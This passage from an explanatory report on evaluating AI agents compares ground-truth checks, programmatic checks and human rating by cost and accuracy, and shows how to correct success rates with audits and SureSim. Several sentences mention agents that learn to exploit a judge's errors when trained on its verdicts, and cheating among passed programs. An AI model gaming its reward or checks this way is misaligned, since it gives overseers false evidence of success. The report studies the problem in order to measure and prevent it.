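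Sharing evaluation code between tasks saves work. *OSWorld* needed only 134 different evaluation functions for its 369 tasks. But a mistake in shared code affects multiple tasks, as in RoboCasa365, where many tasks had the same loose tolerance.

Language models can now do much of this work. *AgentSynth* generates tasks for about $0.10 each, compared with its estimate of $8.80 to $110 for an *OSWorld* task, depending on wages. However, a language model also verifies the results, so the verification is subject to the errors of a learned judge.

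Checks need maintenance too. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes the 15 months after *OSWorld*'s release. The developers had spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks before the release and spent hundreds more on maintenance afterwards, but they still received about 300 reports of problems. A team of about ten people took roughly two months to deal with them. If everyone worked full-time, that was around 3,000 hours, more than it took to build the benchmark.

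Some tasks broke because the outside world changed. One depended on a download option that a website later removed. Others were wrong from the start. One required the agent to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, but its check did not accept both ways of treating the blank line between them.

Human rating also has fixed costs, because someone must write the criteria and find suitable raters. SIMA's first judges needed 16 hours of play, and paying a beginner $15 an hour for that time would cost $240 per game. This figure is only an illustration, because the developers published no training costs and could have recruited people who already knew the games.

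### Costs per episode

Someone has to run an episode before anyone can judge it. A commercial game needs a computer with a graphics processor (GPU), and SIMA's developers run their games on cloud servers but don't report the price. Suppose, for illustration, that such a server costs $1 an hour and an episode takes two minutes, including loading. Running the episode then costs about 3 cents, far less than the $1.25 for five one-minute ratings at $15 an hour.

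The reverse can be true for a physical robot, because a person often has to reset the scene and record the outcome of each trial. Computing can also be the main expense. Li and colleagues give the example of Eurekaverse, which generates training environments and has to train robot policies in them to judge their quality. A full run costs about $15 in language-model fees but also occupies eight GPUs for 24 hours.

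Once a check has been written, running it again costs almost nothing, while each human rating costs about as much as the last. For the 2022 BASALT competition, Milani and colleagues paid $3.75 per comparison of two Minecraft videos, expecting each to take 15 minutes, for a wage of $15 an hour. Raters needed only 5.12 minutes on average, so they earned about $44 an hour. Including bonuses and other expenses, each usable comparison cost $4.87. At the planned wage, 5.12 minutes of work would have cost $1.28, so timing a few raters beforehand could have saved a lot of money.

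*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* put the cost of human evaluation in the previous year's competition at about $100 per submitted agent. The organisers thought this too expensive to repeat throughout the competition, so they planned to pay raters only for the final scores. Before then, participants would compare each other's agents, spending one or two hours per submission. This shifts the work to participants without reducing the hours.

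Judging a ten-second game clip should take much less time than making a BASALT comparison. The Standardised Test Suite showed that judging recordings also saves most of the hours that live interaction takes.

### When does a check pay for itself?

As an illustration, suppose a check takes four hours to write and replaces five one-minute ratings per episode. Four hours is 240 minutes, so the check saves time after

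240 ÷ 5 = 48 episodes

Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumption | Episodes to break even |
|---|---|
| Four hours of writing, five ratings per episode | 48 |
| The same, plus four hours of later repairs | 96 |
| The developer costs three times as much per hour as a rater | 144 |
| The check replaces only one rating per episode | 240 |
| The check replaces one rating, and the developer costs three times as much | 720 |

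The break-even counts are episodes of a single task. Even in the first row, a team that tests each new agent once per task would need 48 agents to break even. For a one-off comparison of two agents, paying raters is much cheaper. In reinforcement learning, where an agent may attempt the same task thousands of times, the check soon costs less than raters would.

If researchers also have to build the environment, 900 hours of work corresponds to 10,800 episodes with five ratings each, though they can spread those episodes over many tasks.

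Break-even calculations like these compare only costs. A check that saves a lot of rating time can still be a bad choice if its verdicts are often wrong.

### Availability and credibility

Wan and colleagues describe this problem as a trade-off between a judge's availability and its credibility. A judge is more available if its verdicts are cheap, arrive early in an episode and can be frequent. Its credibility is how much we can learn about the task from a high score.

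Human verdicts are the most direct evidence of whether a robot did what someone wanted, but they are slow and expensive. At the other extreme, a robot's own model may already calculate a confidence score for an action. Using that score takes almost no extra time or money, but it will also be high for failures the model can't detect. Rules and learned judges fall between the two. *No Free Checker* surveys roughly 150 methods and finds that the more readily available ones tend to be less credible.

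The researchers drew this broad pattern from the literature and did not measure availability and credibility on a common scale. There are exceptions, such as a good ground-truth check for "lift the green cube", which gives credible verdicts using few resources. However, the check takes work to build, and there are many instructions it can't judge.

How much credibility a judge needs also depends on its use. If researchers use it only to rank finished agents or choose training examples, a rare type of error will have little effect on the average. If they train an agent with the judge's verdicts as its reward, the agent may find behavior that triggers the error and learn to repeat it. Rare errors also matter when the judge is a safety monitor that decides whether a robot may carry out an action, because one wrong verdict can damage the robot.

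Wan and colleagues propose nine metrics that developers should report about a judge:

| Use of the judge | Metric | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing data or ranking agents | Independent episodes | The number behind each success rate |
| | Error by type | False successes and false failures separately, with the number of labels |
| | Type of episode | Whether a person, a script or the policy under test controlled the robot |
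| | Agreement with people | How often the judge agrees with people, and how often two people agree |
| | Calibration | Whether, for example, episodes with a score of 0.8 succeed about 80% of the time |
| | Transfer between robots | How much the error changes on a type of robot the judge was not trained on |
| Training agents or blocking unsafe actions | Gain that transfers | The share of an agent's improvement that independent judges confirm |
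| | Error over training | The judge's error on the first and last versions of the agent |
| | False successes under search | Failures that the judge accepts when someone deliberately looks for them |

Developers already have most of the numbers for the first six. The last takes more work, and Wan and colleagues write that nobody in robotics has yet done such a search for a learned judge. The SimAudit study did something similar for ground-truth checks by staging states that a check might misclassify.

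Reporting a check's own errors can be simple. Wan and colleagues mention Provael, a tool that tests whether an attacker can make a robot behave unsafely. Next to each attack's success rate, it prints how often its check flags unsafe behaviour when there is no attack. For the one policy tested so far, this happened in 2 of 50 episodes.

The three main methods compare as follows:

| | Ground-truth check | Programmatic check | Human rating |
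|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | Hours per task, plus the environment if none exists | Hours per task, plus repairs when the game changes | Writing criteria, finding and training raters |
| Cost per verdict | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Paid time for every rating |
| Coverage | Outcomes that a rule can define from the simulator's state | Outcomes that leave recognisable text, colours or actions | Almost any instruction with a visible outcome |
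| Typical errors | Missing conditions, unstated requirements, poor thresholds | Misread text, accidental successes, missed messages | Inattention, ambiguous instructions, events off camera |
| Best use | Training and frequent tests in simulators | Frequent tests in commercial games | Open-ended tasks, final comparisons, auditing checks |

### Correcting a score with known error rates

Suppose researchers have a check that passes 46% of an agent's episodes, and they want to know the agent's true success rate. They ask people to judge 200 randomly chosen episodes and treat those verdicts as correct. The raters judge 104 episodes to be successes and 96 to be failures. The check accepted 88 of the successes and rejected 92 of the failures, so its sensitivity is 88 ÷ 104 = 84.6% and its specificity is 92 ÷ 96 = 95.8%.

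Running the measured-rate formula from the first section backwards gives

(0.46 + 0.958 − 1) ÷ (0.846 + 0.958 − 1) = 52%

With this method, researchers could reuse the check's sensitivity and specificity to correct the next agent's score without paying for more ratings, but only if the check is equally accurate on both agents.

Suppose the next agent truly succeeds 60% of the time but often completes the task in a way that the check marks as a failure, so the check's sensitivity falls to 70%. With the same specificity as before, the check passes 43.7% of the agent's episodes. Correcting this with the old error rates gives 49%, so the new agent appears worse than the first, although it is actually 8 points better.

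A check's error rates can differ between agents. The official rules in *AgentRewardBench*, for example, missed a larger share of one agent's successes than of another's. Training on a check's verdicts can change its error rates even more. Wan and colleagues explain that statistical guarantees about a judge's errors require later episodes to come from the same pool as the test episodes. Retraining the agent changes that pool, so the guarantees no longer apply.

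### Correcting a score with a random audit

A safer approach is to audit every agent separately. Researchers run the check on many episodes, have people judge a small random sample, and use the sample to estimate how far off the check's average is. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Astronomers can use the same method by having a computer classify many galaxy images and correcting the totals with a few images that people have labelled.

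The estimate is

corrected rate = check's success rate + average of (human verdict − check's verdict)

A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The first term comes from the large set of episodes, and the second, called the rectifier, comes from the audited ones. In the sum used to compute the rectifier, a false failure adds 1, a false success subtracts 1, and an episode adds nothing if the check and the rater agree.

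Suppose the check passes 46% of 1,000 episodes. On 200 further episodes, which people also judge, 8% are false failures and 2% are false successes. The corrected rate is

46% + 8% − 2% = 52%

Both terms are uncertain. The variance of the check's success rate is 0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00025. The check and the raters differ in 10% of episodes and the average difference is 0.06, so the rectifier's variance is (0.10 − 0.06²) ÷ 200 = 0.00048. The standard error of the corrected rate is the square root of the sum of the two variances, or 2.7 percentage points. The 200 human verdicts alone would also give an estimate of about 52%, but with a standard error of 3.5 points.

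Reaching 2.7 points with human verdicts alone would take about 340 episodes, so the check saves the ratings for about 140 episodes. At five one-minute ratings per episode, that is about 12 hours per agent. If the episodes cover 100 tasks and each check took four hours to write, it would take about 34 agents to recover the 400 hours spent writing checks. The method is therefore more attractive when the checks already exist.

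Even with an unlimited number of automatic episodes, the rectifier alone would leave a standard error of 2.2 points. Getting below that requires auditing more episodes or using a check that agrees with people more often.

An inaccurate check can make the estimate worse. The correction helps only if the differences between the check's verdicts and the human verdicts vary less than the human verdicts do. For an agent that succeeds about half the time, the benefit disappears once the check is wrong in roughly a quarter of episodes. For an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, it disappears at an error rate of roughly 9%, because the human verdicts vary much less when nearly all of them are failures.

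Researchers also can't reuse the 6-point correction for another agent, even if the check's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. An agent that succeeds only 10% of the time gives the check few successes to miss and many failures to wrongly accept. With the error rates above, about 1.5% of its episodes would be false failures and 3.8% false successes, so the correction would be about −2 points instead of +6.

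The audit also treats the human verdicts as correct, so any bias in them carries over to the corrected rate. Paying for a majority vote on each audited episode can therefore be worthwhile for a weak agent.

*SIMA 2* also used human ratings to calibrate reward models, which score an agent's behaviour during training. If researchers adjust such a judge to match certain ratings, they need different ones to audit it, or it will look more accurate than it is.

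### Why auditing only failures or only successes misleads

Reviewing only the failures can reveal false failures but not false successes, so it can only raise the agent's score. This approach is tempting because developers have to look at failures anyway to improve the agent.

In the example, the check passes 460 of the 1,000 episodes and fails 540. Suppose that these episodes have the same error rates as the audited ones, so 80 of the failures should have been successes and 20 of the successes should have been failures:

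| Episodes reviewed | Errors found | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Failures only | 80 false failures | 54% |
| Successes only | 20 false successes | 44% |
| Both | 80 false failures and 20 false successes | 52% |

Reviewing every success makes the estimate worse than leaving the check's 46% alone.

Several of the audits in earlier sections checked only failures or only successes. Chu and colleagues reviewed only failed robot episodes, while FAEA looked for cheating only among programs that had passed. In RoboCasa365, nearly all the defects that SimAudit found cause false successes, so reviewing only failures would miss most of the problems.

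Researchers don't have to audit passed and failed episodes equally, as long as they choose episodes at random within each group and weight the results by the group's size. In the example, the check is wrong on 15% of the episodes it fails but only 4% of those it passes. The estimate is most precise when about two-thirds of the audited episodes are failures. A small pilot audit of both groups would be enough to choose a reasonable split.

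### SureSim: combining simulated and physical trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied prediction-powered inference to robots with a method called SureSim, which combines cheap simulated trials with expensive trials on a physical robot. They recreate each physical scene in a simulator, run the same policy in both, and use the average difference in results to correct the results of many additional simulations.

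They tested this with a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Software generated a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. The additional simulations used objects from an existing collection of more than 2,100 models. A trial could earn partial credit, such as half a point if the robot grasped the object but didn't complete the task.

Researchers tested how well a policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate handled other objects. They ran five physical trials per object. Because tiny changes in an object's position can change the outcome, they simulated 20 slightly different positions for each position used in the physical trials and averaged the results. The simulated and physical scores had a correlation of 0.72.

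With 60 objects tested both physically and in simulation, and 700 more in simulation only, the 90% confidence interval for the policy's average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 using the physical trials alone. SureSim used over 25% fewer physical trials than would have been needed to get an equally narrow interval without simulation. For a second policy, which had learned to put seven kinds of object into a box, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%.

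These savings are in physical trials only. The researchers also had to scan the room, align the simulated cameras with the real ones, and adjust the lighting until the policy performed well in simulation. A laboratory that already has a matching simulator would benefit most.

The method failed when the researchers excluded the starting position that was hardest for the second policy. This position was harder than the other three both in simulation and on the physical robot. Among those three, the simulator could not predict which trials would go better. The correlation fell to about −0.05, and simulation gave no benefit, however many trials the researchers added. A good correlation over a varied set of tasks may therefore come mostly from the obvious differences between easy and hard ones, so researchers should measure it again if they narrow the set.

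Judging the same episode as the raters, as a check can, is easier than predicting a separate physical trial from a simulation. In the invented audit example, the correlation between the check and the raters is 0.81. But both kinds of correction apply only to the audited agent. Badithela and colleagues tested policies that did not change during the evaluation, and Wan and colleagues argue that a retrained policy would need new paired trials.
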